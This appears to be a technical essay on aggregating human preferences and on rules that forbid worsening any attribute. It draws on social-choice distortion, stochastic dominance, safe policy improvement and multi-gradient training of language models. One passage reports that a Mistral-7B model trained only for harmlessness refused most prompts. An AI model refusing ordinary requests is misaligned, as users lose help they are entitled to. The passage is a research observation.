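The two kinds of answer can also contradict each other. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that about 60% of feedback on AI responses could give contradictory preferences depending on whether raters scored or ranked the responses. Economists have studied a similar conflict for decades. They call it preference reversal, and it occurs when people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) collects 314 experiments on it from 42 studies.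 Whitfill and Slocum's procedure prevents outright reversals because labelers rank the responses first and then price only the difference, but it doesn't make the prices accurate. On a small set of shared items, their labelers agreed only about 67% of the time.

Individual tradeoff weights are even harder to measure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of people's stated priorities and their ratings of AI responses. With short histories for each person, estimates of how much that person cared about particular features reproduced poorly, even though people differed in stable ways. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers may reflect no preference at all. In that case, neither a choice nor an amount is informative.

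### When the choices come from many people

Whitfill and Slocum assume that one developer's preferences set the standard. AI companies usually pool choices from many people, so leaving out amounts also leaves out how strongly each person feels. Theorists measure the resulting loss by distortion, where 1 means no loss. Distortion is the total utility of the best option divided by the total utility of the option a voting rule picks, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the votes.

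An example adapted from Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, needs only two options and 100 voters:

| Voters | Utility of A for each | Utility of B for each | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.49 | A |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Total utility | 25.5 | 74.5 | tie |

The vote is tied, so a rule may pick A even though B is worth almost three times as much. A rule that always picks B in a tie fails the same way when the voters with strong preferences favor A. The voters here correspond to the prompts in the impossibility theorem.

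More options can make the loss much larger. Suppose each voter's utilities sum to 1 and the option with the most first places wins. Among ten options, the winner has at least a tenth of the first places, and each of those voters must value it at 0.1 or more. Its average utility is at least 0.01, and no option can average more than 1, so the distortion can't exceed 100. In general, the bound is the square of the number of options. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) notes that no rule without randomness can improve on that rate of growth, but choosing partly at random reduces it to the square root of the number of options. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) shows that also asking each voter some numerical questions can keep the distortion below a constant, if the number of questions per voter grows slowly with the number of options.

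People who sometimes choose the worse option help too, because how often they do so reveals something about strength. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analysed this case for language models. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley-Terry model with reliability $\beta$, which multiplies the utility gap in the formula above. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

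$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible responses. The bound is 1.08 for $\beta=1$, 2.53 for $\beta=5$ and 5.0 for $\beta=10$. More reliable choosers make the worst case worse, because a nearly certain choice says little about strength.

To see why, take $\beta=5$. Suppose 2.5% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. When A is compared with another response, the first group almost always chooses A, and the rest choose the other response only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. A has an average utility of about 0.025 and each of the others about 0.01, but no one could infer this difference from the choices.

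The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits one score per response and trains the model to get high scores. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum when choices are very reliable. This distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the model must also stay close to its starting version, as it usually must in practice. Nash learning, an alternative, looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats in head-to-head choices, and it achieves the minimum in both settings.

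Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one could remove much of this loss without asking for amounts. With one comparison per person, an indifferent population can look the same as one split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured.

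*Beyond the worst case* (2023) notes that distortion describes the worst case, however rare. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and assumed that everyone chose the coffee they had rated higher. The theoretical bound on the loss is infinite under these conditions. But when Nash learning gave everyone the same mix of coffees, the best permitted mix for the worst-off of six groups was worth only 1.28 times what that group got. Letting the mix vary by group cut this ratio to 1.08.

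An equal mix of the four coffees, with no learning, gave an average welfare of 1.12. Nash learning with one mix for everyone raised that average but lowered welfare for several groups. If each group's welfare counts as an attribute, a rule against worsening any attribute would have forbidden the change.

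## What does a rule that forbids any worsening guarantee?

A rule against worsening any attribute forbids many changes that people would welcome, but it gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone's tradeoff weights. If a new state dominates the old one, every monotone value function assigns it at least as high a value. This is because the attributes can be changed one at a time. Each step improves one attribute or leaves it alone, and a monotone value function never falls at such a step. If improving any attribute always adds some value, the new state is strictly better.

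The converse also holds. Suppose the new state differs from the old one but doesn't dominate it. Then at least one attribute has fallen, by some amount $\ell$. Let $G$ be the total change in all the other attributes, and imagine someone who gives the fallen attribute a weight of $M$ and every other attribute a weight of 1. For this person, value changes by

$$G - M\ell,$$

which is negative whenever $M$ is greater than $G/\ell$. The move from (2, 2, 6, 6) to (5, 5, 5, 5) takes one unit from diversity and adds five units in total elsewhere. Anyone who values a unit of diversity at more than five units of any other attribute would rather stay at the start.

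So directions alone can justify exactly the dominating changes. Knowing that value is a weighted sum wouldn't let a designer who learns only the directions permit any others, because the person in the proof already has a weighted sum. Additivity does make the weights easy to learn.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

A related result covers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stricter rule, under which the system holds the unmentioned attributes constant. Write $s_J$ for the attributes the proxy names, $s_K$ for the unmentioned ones and $s_K^{(0)}$ for the unmentioned ones at the start. Their proxy is the true value function $U$ with the unmentioned attributes frozen at their starting levels:

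$$\tilde U(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K^{(0)}).$$

The proxy then equals true value at every state the system can reach, so a single substitution proves that a gain in one is an equal gain in the other.

A no-worsening rule is less strict because it lets the unmentioned attributes rise. If none of them falls, monotonicity gives

$$U(s_J, s_K) \ge U(s_J, s_K^{(0)}) = \tilde U(s_J).$$

The two sides are equal at the start, so the gain in the proxy is now a lower bound on the gain in true value. In the recommender, the proxy for ad revenue and engagement quality would be their sum plus 12. Moving from (2, 2, 6, 6) to (3, 3, 6.5, 6) raises this proxy by 2 and true value by 2.5. The stricter rule would forbid the move because diversity changes, even though it improves. By specifying one bit per unmentioned attribute, the designer therefore gets a rule that no longer blocks improvements.

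Some restriction of this kind is necessary. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if a system may do anything that raises its proxy, the best gain people can guarantee is zero, which they get by switching the system off immediately. If they leave it on, it might cut diversity enormously for a tiny increase in revenue.

Both versions of the result still require the proxy to contain the true tradeoffs among the attributes it names. Suppose the designer wrongly gives revenue ten times the weight of quality. Moving from (2, 2, 6, 6) to (2.2, 0.5, 6, 6) then counts as a gain, although true value falls from 16 to 14.7. The designer can avoid having to specify these tradeoffs by applying the no-worsening rule to the named attributes as well. Every permitted change is then safe even if the proxy's tradeoffs are wrong, and the proxy only affects which permitted change the system picks.

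The system also has to protect attributes nobody has told it about, which is harder. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to hold a large and unknown set of attributes constant, and a rule that lets them rise but not fall also needs a list of them.

### Where the slack goes

If the recommender starts at (2, 2, 6, 6) and uses all 20 units of slack without lowering any attribute, it ends with a true value between 17.48 and 19.48:

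| Use of the slack | End state | True value | Value if diversity counts tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the start) | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 | 70 |
| All on diversity | (2, 2, 7.48, 6) | 17.48 | 84.8 |
| Diversity and well-being equally | (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78) | 17.56 | 78.6 |
| All on ad revenue | (4.90, 2, 6, 6) | 18.90 | 72.9 |
| Revenue and quality equally | (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 19.48 | 73.5 |
| Forbidden by the rule | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | 65 |

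Low attributes take less to raise, so the same slack raises them further. Following the rule yields between 1.48 and 3.48 of the four units of value available above the start. The rule doesn't guarantee even 1.48, because a system that does nothing also obeys it.

The last column is for someone who values diversity ten times as much as anything else. This person ranks the outcomes very differently, but every permitted outcome is still better than the start, while the state (5, 5, 5, 5) is not.

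### Uncertain outcomes

So far we have assumed that the result of each action is certain. In practice, a system chooses between lotteries, which assign probabilities to different results, so the rule must define when one lottery is no worse than another.

The standard answer for a single attribute is first-order stochastic dominance. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) defines lottery A as dominating lottery B if, for every possible result, A is at least as likely as B to yield something at least that good, and for some result A is more likely to. In Tarsney's example, two tickets depend on one toss of a fair coin. The first pays $1 on heads and the second pays $2 on tails. The second dominates because it has the same chance of winning and a bigger prize, even though the first turns out better if the coin lands heads.

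Let $F(t)$ and $G(t)$ be the probabilities that A and B yield $t$ or less. A first-order dominates B if $F(t) \le G(t)$ for every $t$ and $F(t) < G(t)$ for some $t$. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, state the equivalent condition on preferences, which is that everyone whose utility never falls with more of the attribute expects at least as much utility from A as from B. This is the dominance theorem with expected utility in place of value, and applying it requires knowing only the direction of improvement.

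Second-order stochastic dominance adds risk aversion, the assumption that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. It asks only that

$$\int_{-\infty}^{x} [G(t) - F(t)]\,dt \ge 0$$

for every $x$, again with a strict inequality somewhere. A may then do worse at some levels if it has already done sufficiently better at lower ones.

| Lottery A | Lottery B | Does A first-order dominate? | Does A second-order dominate? |
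|---|---|---|---|
| $2 on tails | $1 on heads | yes | yes |
| $1 for certain | coin flip between $0 and $2 | no | yes |
| 99% chance of $1 million, otherwise $0 | $1 for certain | no | no |
| coin flip between winning $12 and losing $10 | nothing | no | no |

Risk aversion requires more than a direction of improvement, because it compares the value of one step with the value of another and so depends on the scale. If the amounts in the second row were squared, the choice would be between 1 for certain and a coin flip between 0 and 4, and the certain option would no longer dominate. First-order dominance survives any rescaling that keeps the amounts in the same order, which matters for attributes like community well-being that have no natural unit.

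For several attributes, lottery A dominates lottery B if every monotone value function has at least as high an expectation under A as under B. *Some remarks on associated random fields, random measures and point processes* (2019) gives an equivalent condition, usually called Strassen's theorem: the results of the two lotteries can be paired, keeping each lottery's probabilities, so that A's result is never worse than B's on any attribute. *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* (2024) gives another, which amounts to A being at least as likely as B to pass each monotone rule for sorting results into acceptable and unacceptable. With nine good-or-bad attributes, there are about $2.9 \times 10^{41}$ such rules.

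When outcomes are uncertain, a rule that checks each attribute separately can miss a worsening. Suppose lottery A makes revenue and diversity both high or both low, and lottery B makes exactly one of them high, with equal chances in each case. Each attribute has a 50% chance of being high under both lotteries, so checking them one by one shows no difference. But someone who needs both to be high prefers A, and someone who needs only one prefers B. Separate checks suffice only when value is a sum of separate contributions from each attribute. Additivity therefore helps here, although it didn't help when outcomes were certain.

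### Why a strict rule forbids nearly everything

Almost no real action can meet this standard. If the baseline is certain, an action with uncertain results dominates it only if no possible result leaves any attribute below its baseline level. If there is any chance of a fall, however small, some monotone value function assigns that fall a loss large enough to make the action worse than the baseline.

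Leshno and Levy illustrate how extreme this is with a choice between a certain dollar and a 99% chance of $1 million. They doubt that anyone would take the dollar, but someone who wants one dollar and has no use for more would, and that preference is both monotone and risk-averse. The standard is even harder to meet with more attributes. If an action has an independent 1% chance of lowering each of 20 attributes, the chance that it lowers at least one is 18%.

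The natural remedy is to tolerate small risks, but choosing which risks to tolerate implies a judgment about tradeoffs. Suppose an action raises ad revenue by 2 for certain and has a 1% chance of lowering diversity by 1. If value is a weighted sum and a unit of diversity is worth $w$ units of revenue, the expected gain is $2 - 0.01w$, so permitting the action is right only if $w$ is below 200.

That may be a safe assumption, but the same 1% tolerance would permit an action that raises revenue by only 0.001, and taking that action is right only if $w$ is below 0.1. In the recommender, where $w$ is 1, the action makes things worse on average. To avoid this mistake, the tolerance has to depend on how much the action gains and how much it might lose, so choosing a tolerance means making a tradeoff. Small risks also add up, and after 100 independent actions with a 1% risk each, the chance of at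 least one fall is 63%.

### Leaving out extreme preferences

Leshno and Levy respond by giving up the guarantee for everyone and keeping it for most people. Their almost stochastic dominance starts from the area between the curves $F$ and $G$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of that area on which A may do worse, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. They prove that A passes this test exactly when it has at least as high an expected utility as B for everyone whose marginal utility $u'$, the value of one more unit, satisfies

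$$\frac{\text{largest } u'}{\text{smallest } u'} \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1.$$

In the million-dollar example, A does worse only below one dollar, where the area is 0.01. The rest of the area is about 990,000, so the bound is about 99 million. A is therefore better for anyone who values no dollar between zero and a million more than 99 million times as much as any other. This condition excludes almost no one except a person who has no use for a second dollar.

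The bound still limits tradeoffs. At $\varepsilon = 0$ there is no limit, and the test is ordinary first-order dominance. As $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, the ratio approaches 1, so every dollar counts the same and the test becomes a comparison of expected values. Leshno and Levy say that $\varepsilon$ is subjective and suggest finding it by experiment. Researchers would offer people a gamble that just fails to dominate its rival, then raise the gamble's top prize until, say, 95% of them choose it.

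With one attribute, the ratio compares two amounts of the same thing. With several, the ratio between the marginal utilities of two attributes at one state is the tradeoff weight itself. *Multivariate Almost Stochastic Dominance* likewise describes the method as one that limits ratios of marginal utilities. (Leshno and Levy's version for risk-averse people needed a repair: *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to their theorem and a corrected definition.)

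Repeating a favourable gamble doesn't remove the need for such a limit. In another of Leshno and Levy's examples, stocks return 12% with a 90% chance and 5% otherwise, while bonds return 7% or 9%. However long investors hold them, stocks could still finish below the worst result for bonds, so they never first-order dominate. The share of the area where stocks do worse shrinks toward zero over time, and stocks become better for a wider range of preferences. But investors with some ordinary-looking utility functions who prefer bonds for one period also prefer them for any number of periods.

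### Background uncertainty

Another reply is to keep strict dominance and note that the baseline is uncertain too. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) prove in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* that whenever lottery A has a higher mean than lottery B, there is an independent background risk that, when added to both, makes A first-order dominate B.

Tarsney, who found the effect independently, explains it with a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cost one. Suppose many other lives are already at stake, and call the total without the gamble the background. For any total $x$, winning lifts the total to $x$ or above if the background is within two units below $x$. Losing drops the total below $x$ if the background is within one unit above. Since winning and losing are equally likely, the gamble raises the chance of reaching $x$ whenever the background is more likely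 to fall in the two-unit range than in the one-unit range. This is true at every $x$ if the background's probability density never varies by more than a factor of two within three units. A broad enough distribution meets this condition, as long as its tails don't thin out too fast.

The background risk can be modest. For a coin flip between winning $12 and losing $10, Pomatto and colleagues construct a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525, which they compare to the risks people face from unemployment or house prices. Tarsney assumes a background risk that falls within 500 lives of its centre 95% of the time, and considers a gamble with a 50% chance of losing one life and a smaller chance of saving two. The gamble has positive expected value once the chance of saving two exceeds 25%, and is dominant once that chance exceeds 25.2%.

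For long shots, stochastic dominance requires better odds than a positive expected value does. If the prize is 2,000 lives instead of two, the expected value turns positive at a chance of 0.025%, but dominance requires 0.3%. Tarsney counts this in favour of stochastic dominance as a general theory of rational choice, since people who follow it can decline gambles with tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

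Background uncertainty can make a no-worsening rule permit some risky actions, but not tradeoffs between attributes. Whatever the background, one lottery can dominate another only if its mean is higher, and with several attributes, its mean must be higher on each. An action that might lower diversity but raises it on average could therefore become permissible. The move from (2, 2, 6, 6) to (5, 5, 5, 5) lowers diversity for certain, so no background risk can make it permissible.

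The attributes also can't be pooled without weights. Tarsney notes that stochastic dominance is ordinal but that his argument isn't, because it adds what an option yields to what the world already contains. That works for lives, or for total value, which is the source of uncertainty he has in mind. But adding diversity to revenue requires deciding how much each is worth.

The background must also have no worst possible level. If it had one, a gamble that can subtract one unit from it would create a new chance of something worse, and dominance would fail. A normal distribution has no worst level, but Pomatto and colleagues show that its tails are too thin. These conditions fit the total value of the universe better than the diversity of a platform's posts.

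### Testing a new policy against the old one

Statisticians and machine learning researchers accept a small chance of error and state it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a family of methods that do this, known as Seldonian algorithms. The user sets a limit, such as a 5% chance of harm, and the algorithm returns a solution only if the data give enough evidence that the solution meets the limit.

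Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, built a no-worsening rule of this kind. They start from records of decisions made under a baseline policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. If $J_k$ is the expected total reward on objective $k$, a new policy $\pi$ may replace the baseline $\pi_b$ only if

$$P\big(J_k(\pi) - J_k(\pi_b) > -\zeta \text{ for every } k\big) > 1 - \delta.$$

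The user picks the tolerance $\zeta$, the error rate $\delta$, and the weights used to choose among the policies that pass. Satija and colleagues see the rule as protection against bad weights, since users can try different ones without making any objective worse.

The formal guarantee for their main method is much weaker than this suggests. It allows a loss on each objective of up to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest possible value, where $\epsilon$ limits how far the new policy departs from the old one and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. The experiments used a $\gamma$ of 0.99 and fixed $\epsilon$ settings of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Even at the smallest setting, the allowed loss equals the largest possible value, and at the other two it is more than any policy could lose.

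The evidence for safety therefore comes from the tests. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, the agent had to reach a goal quickly and stay out of pits. Maximising the weighted sum alone often made one objective worse than it was under the baseline, however much data there was. Satija and colleagues report that their methods kept such failures below the 10% limit.

They also used hospital records from 20,954 patients to look for better treatments for sepsis. The two objectives were to keep patients alive and to avoid treatments that doctors rarely gave.

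| Policy | Survival score (higher is better) | Rare-treatment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only, no rule | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only, with the rule | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Both weighted equally, no rule | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Both weighted equally, with the rule | 86.8 | 2.5 |

The unrestricted survival policy scores best on survival, but that score is estimated from old records and is least reliable for treatments that doctors seldom tried. The policy recommended vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, in 562 of the 722 patient conditions where doctors usually gave none. The policy with equal weights and the rule recommended them in 93. Satija and colleagues warn that none of these policies is ready for use in hospitals.

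The rule kept bad weights from causing harm, but it didn't correct for them. With survival as the only goal, the search gained 1.3 points over the doctors. With equal weights, it gained 22 points and cut rare treatments by four fifths. At least by these estimates, a large improvement on both objectives was available, but whether the search found it depended on the weights.

These tests compare averages. A change that replaces a guaranteed diversity of 6 with an equal chance of 5 or 7.4 raises the average to 6.2 and would pass, though it is worse for anyone who considers a fall below 6 a disaster. Higher averages on every attribute guarantee a higher expected value only if value is a weighted sum of the attributes.

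Later methods keep the same structure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes an algorithm that selects a candidate model using one part of the data, tests it on another, and returns "No Solution Found" if it can't certify the candidate as safe. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a method for a single outcome that falls back on the baseline wherever the evidence is too weak. In more than 2,000 simulated runs, this method adopted a worse policy at most 5% of the time.

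*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) returns to the case of several outcomes. The experimenter chooses a goal to improve and other outcomes, called guardrails, to protect, then sets how much each guardrail may worsen. A limit of zero allows no worsening. If no policy passes, the method keeps the baseline. Earlier methods often set aside part of the data for testing. SNPL uses all the data for both choosing and testing, and it found acceptable policies up to four times as often.

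Setting the permitted fall to zero makes the rule very hard to satisfy, even for harmless changes. If a policy leaves an attribute's average unchanged, it will pass a test for no decline with a 5% error rate at most 5% of the time. The rule will therefore nearly always block the policy, unless someone can show by other means that it doesn't affect the attribute. Allowing a small fall solves this, but halving the permitted fall then requires about four times as much data. The number of attributes matters less. Going from one attribute to 20, with a total error rate of 10% split among them, also requires about four times as much data, if each attribute clears its limit by a similar margin.

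Cho and colleagues tested their method on a technology company's trial of text messages to users, with 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 observations for choosing among them. In the hardest comparisons, the gap between a policy's result and its limit was only 0.008 of the standard error, the typical error of the estimate. With a gap that small, they would need over 300 million observations for an even chance of certifying one such policy on one outcome. The experimenters allowed no fall in user retention, but they let message costs rise by up to 50%. They could not have set the 50% limit from the direction of improvement alone, because it depends on how much retention is worth in money.

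## How often is there a change that makes nothing worse?

When outcomes are certain, a no-worsening rule permits an improvement only if the new state dominates the old one, so the usefulness of the guarantee depends on how often a dominating state is available.

### Dominance between random states

Draw two states at random, and suppose their attributes are independent and never tie. The first state is better on all $d$ attributes with probability $2^{-d}$, and so is the second. Directions alone therefore rank the pair with probability

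$$2^{1-d},$$

which is 50% for two attributes, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten.

But a system usually has many alternatives, and it needs only one that dominates its current state. A better measure is how many of $n$ random states are undominated, because a system that starts at one of these has no permitted improvement. Call the expected number $M(n,d)$. Hwang and Tsai (2018), in *Multivariate records based on dominance*, give relations that allow an exact calculation. Sort the states from best to worst on one attribute. Only the $k-1$ states above the $k$th can dominate it, and to do so one of them must also beat it on the other $d-1$ attributes. The $k$th state is therefore undominated with probability $M(k,d-1)/k$, and adding these up gives

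$$M(n,d)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{M(k,d-1)}{k},\qquad M(n,1)=1.$$

For a million random states, the results are:

| Attributes | Chance that two states are ranked | Undominated states in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14 |
| 5 | 6% | 1,880 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 103,000 |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 895,000 |

So with ten attributes, about a tenth of starting states allow no improvement, and with 20 attributes almost nine tenths do.

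The usual approximation for $n$ states and a fixed number of attributes $d$ is $(\ln n)^{d-1}/(d-1)!$. With a million states, it is good for two attributes and tolerable for five, where it gives 1,518. For 20 attributes it gives 38,000 instead of 895,000, because a million states is far too few for it to apply.

Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, study what happens when the number of attributes grows with the number of states, $n$. Earlier work had found a threshold near $\ln n$ attributes, which is about 14 for a million states. Well below this threshold almost every state is dominated, and well above it almost none is. Ilienko and Jin prove a second threshold at about $2.885\ln n$ attributes, or 40 for a million states, beyond which probably no state dominates any other.

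The first threshold implies that, for a typical starting state to remain improvable, the number of alternatives must grow roughly like $e^d$, where $d$ is the number of attributes. Each extra attribute therefore requires nearly three times as many alternatives. Combining a modest number of decisions can supply many alternatives, since 20 yes-or-no decisions give about a million combinations.

Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, measured how the number of attributes affects the share of combinations that are undominated, meaning that no other combination is better on at least one attribute and worse on none. Their random test problems had ten yes-or-no decisions, giving 1,024 combinations, and each decision contributed separately to each attribute. Fewer than 5% of the combinations were undominated with two attributes, about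 50% with seven, and more than 99% with 20.

### Attributes that move together and attributes that compete

Real attributes are rarely independent. As Allmendinger and colleagues note, positive correlation makes dominance more likely and negative correlation makes it less likely.

Positive correlation between attributes can greatly increase the share of pairs that the directions rank. Suppose each attribute is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, both normally distributed with equal variance, so that any two attributes have a correlation of 0.5. One state beats another on all $d$ attributes if its advantage on the shared part is larger than its worst disadvantage on the separate parts. This happens with probability $1/(d+1)$. Either state can be the better one, so the directions rank a random pair with probability $2/(d+1)$. For ten attributes that is 18%, compared with 0.2% if they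 were independent, and is about what three or four independent attributes would give. Twenty correlated attributes behave like four or five independent ones. The rule can therefore still be useful with a long list of attributes if many of them measure nearly the same thing.

Competition between attributes has the opposite effect. Hwang and Tsai also consider random states whose attributes can't add up to more than a fixed total, which is close to the recommender's situation. The number of undominated states then grows like $n^{(d-1)/d}$, much faster than any power of $\ln n$. Among a million states with five attributes, their formula gives about 257,000 undominated states instead of 1,880, even though the correlation between any two attributes is only −0.2. With 20 attributes, all but about seven of the million are undominated.

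### Searching for an improvement

An optimiser, though, can work out which small changes would improve each attribute and look for one that improves them all, rather than drawing states at random.

Suppose the recommender has two settings. Each unit of the first raises ad revenue by 3 and lowers diversity by 1. Each unit of the second raises diversity by 1 and does not change revenue. The gradient of an attribute lists these effects, so the gradient of revenue is (3, 0) and the gradient of diversity is (−1, 1). A small change improves an attribute if it makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the attribute's gradient. These changes fill half the space of possible changes. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, 2026) explains that the changes that improve every attribute lie where all the halves overlap. Here the overlap includes the change (1, 2),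 which raises revenue by 3 and diversity by 1.

A change that improves every attribute exists exactly when no weighted average of the attributes' gradients is zero. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a point Pareto-critical when some weighted average is zero. At such a point, the same weighted average of the attributes' rates of improvement is zero for every possible change, so the rates can't all be positive. Otherwise, every gradient makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the weighted average closest to zero, because if one didn't, shifting some weight to that gradient would bring the average even closer to zero. A small step in the direction of that average therefore improves every attribute.

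How often do gradients cancel by chance? A theorem that Wendel proved in 1962 answers this for independent random gradients that are as likely to point one way as the opposite way. With $d$ attributes and $k$ settings, a change that improves every attribute exists with probability

$$\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{d-1}{i}.$$

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) restates this as the chance that $d-1$ tosses of a fair coin give at most $k-1$ heads. With 10 settings, the probability is 100% for 10 attributes, 50% for 20 and about 3% for 30.

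The proof counts regions. With three attributes and two settings, three lines through a point, one at right angles to each gradient, cut the plane of possible changes into six wedges. Each wedge has a different pattern of attributes that improve and attributes that get worse. Eight patterns are conceivable, so two are impossible. Reversing a gradient swaps "better" and "worse" for its attribute, and every combination of reversals is equally likely, so "all better" is one of the six possible patterns with probability 6/8. *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) proves the general case by reversing the vectors in this way and showing that the count is the same for almost any set of vectors.

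With more settings, the chance that an improvement exists drops more abruptly as attributes are added. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) places the drop at twice as many attributes as settings. With 1,000 settings, an improvement exists 99% of the time for 1,900 attributes and less than 2% of the time for 2,100.

This is much more promising than the result for random states. In the test problems with 20 attributes, fewer than 1% of the combinations could be improved when there were ten yes-or-no decisions, compared with 50% when there were ten continuous settings. A system can only reverse a yes-or-no decision, but it can move a continuous setting up or down by any amount, so it can offset a small loss from one setting with a small gain from another.

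However, Wendel's theorem overestimates the chance of a joint improvement in systems that someone has already optimised. *The minimum neighborliness of a random polytope* (2023) cites a bound which shows that the symmetric case is the least favourable, but the bound holds only when all the gradients come independently from the same distribution. If two attributes have exactly opposite gradients, no joint improvement is possible, however many settings the system has. An optimiser that keeps taking joint improvements will stop only where the gradients cancel, so the assumption of random gradients fits only the start of its work.

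### Improving a language model on several attributes at once

A language model has billions of adjustable parameters, and developers train it on a handful of objectives, so it has more than enough parameters for a change that makes nothing worse. Finding one depends instead on how strongly the objectives conflict. Researchers measure this by the cosine of the angle between two objectives' gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

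*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models on one objective after another. For compatible measures of quality, the gradients were nearly at right angles, and both objectives improved. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared the gradient of a user's training task with the gradient for safety. The cosine between them was 0.02 when the user's data contained nothing harmful and fell to −0.16 when all of it was harmful. Improving one objective must harm the other only when the cosine is −1, though the paper treats any negative cosine as a sign of this conflict. At −0.16, a change in the direction halfway between the two gradients improves each objective about 65% as fast as a change along its own gradient would, compared with 71% when the gradients are at right angles.

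The multiple-gradient descent algorithm searches for such changes. At each step, it finds the weighted average of the gradients that is closest to zero and moves in that direction. In the two-setting example, adding the gradients gives (2, 1), which raises revenue by 6 and lowers diversity by 1. Multiple-gradient descent instead gives the revenue gradient a weight of 0.29 and the diversity gradient a weight of 0.71. This produces (0.18, 0.71), which raises both revenue and diversity by 0.53.

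The gains are equal because the algorithm improves all the objectives it gives weight to at the same rate, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*. But the rates depend on the units. If the designer counts revenue in tenths of a unit, the algorithm picks a different change, which raises diversity ten times as fast as revenue when both are measured in the original units. The directions of improvement determine which changes are permitted, regardless of units, but the algorithm's choice among those changes also depends on the designer's arbitrary choice of units. One version of the method avoids this by first scaling every gradient to the same length.

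They tested their method on Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Weighted sum with self-adjusting weights | 6.93 | 6.08 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 |
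| Multiple-gradient descent, gradients scaled to equal length | 7.48 | 7.92 |

Training on either objective alone sharply lowered the score on the other. The model trained only for harmlessness refused to answer most prompts. Both versions of multiple-gradient descent greatly improved both scores, so the original model was far from the frontier. The scores come from the same automatic raters that guided the training, which probably inflates them for all the trained models, but the version with scaled gradients also did well when GPT-4o judged the responses.

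The self-adjusting weighted sum did almost as well as plain multiple-gradient descent. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) notes that in large studies, ordinary training matched specialised methods once the weights were well tuned. This weakens the case for the algorithms but not for the rule, because tuning the weights means choosing a tradeoff.

Chen and colleagues trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. In 60% of their 92,858 examples, the better of two summaries was the longer one. Their method starts from a weighted sum of the gradients and corrects it toward the objective that would gain least. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it improved both objectives, while methods without the correction generally improved the heavily weighted objective at the expense of the other.

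The joint gain occurred even though most of the examples conflict. On a conflicting example, the scores for quality and conciseness always add up to 1, so any gain on one is an equal loss on the other. The joint gain must therefore come from the examples in which the shorter summary was also the better one. Whether an improvement exists can depend on what the designer counts as an attribute. A rule that protected the two averages would permit this training, but a rule that protected both scores on every example would forbid any change to the scores on the conflicting ones.

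### Where the calculation fails in practice

Every attribute is guaranteed to improve only if the step is small enough and follows the calculated change exactly. Most training programs pass the calculated change to an optimiser such as Adam, which blends it with earlier steps and rescales each parameter separately. Hattler and colleagues point out that the final step may then harm an objective, so they skip the parameters that Adam would move against the calculated change. This reduced the error by 19 to 28% in neural networks trained to solve physics equations, although it doesn't strictly guarantee that every objective improves.

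They rejected a stricter remedy, which would update a parameter only if every objective agreed on which way to move it. The share of such parameters halves with each added objective, just as the chance that one random state dominates another does. It is better to let one parameter make up for a loss from another and require only that the total effect on each objective be good.

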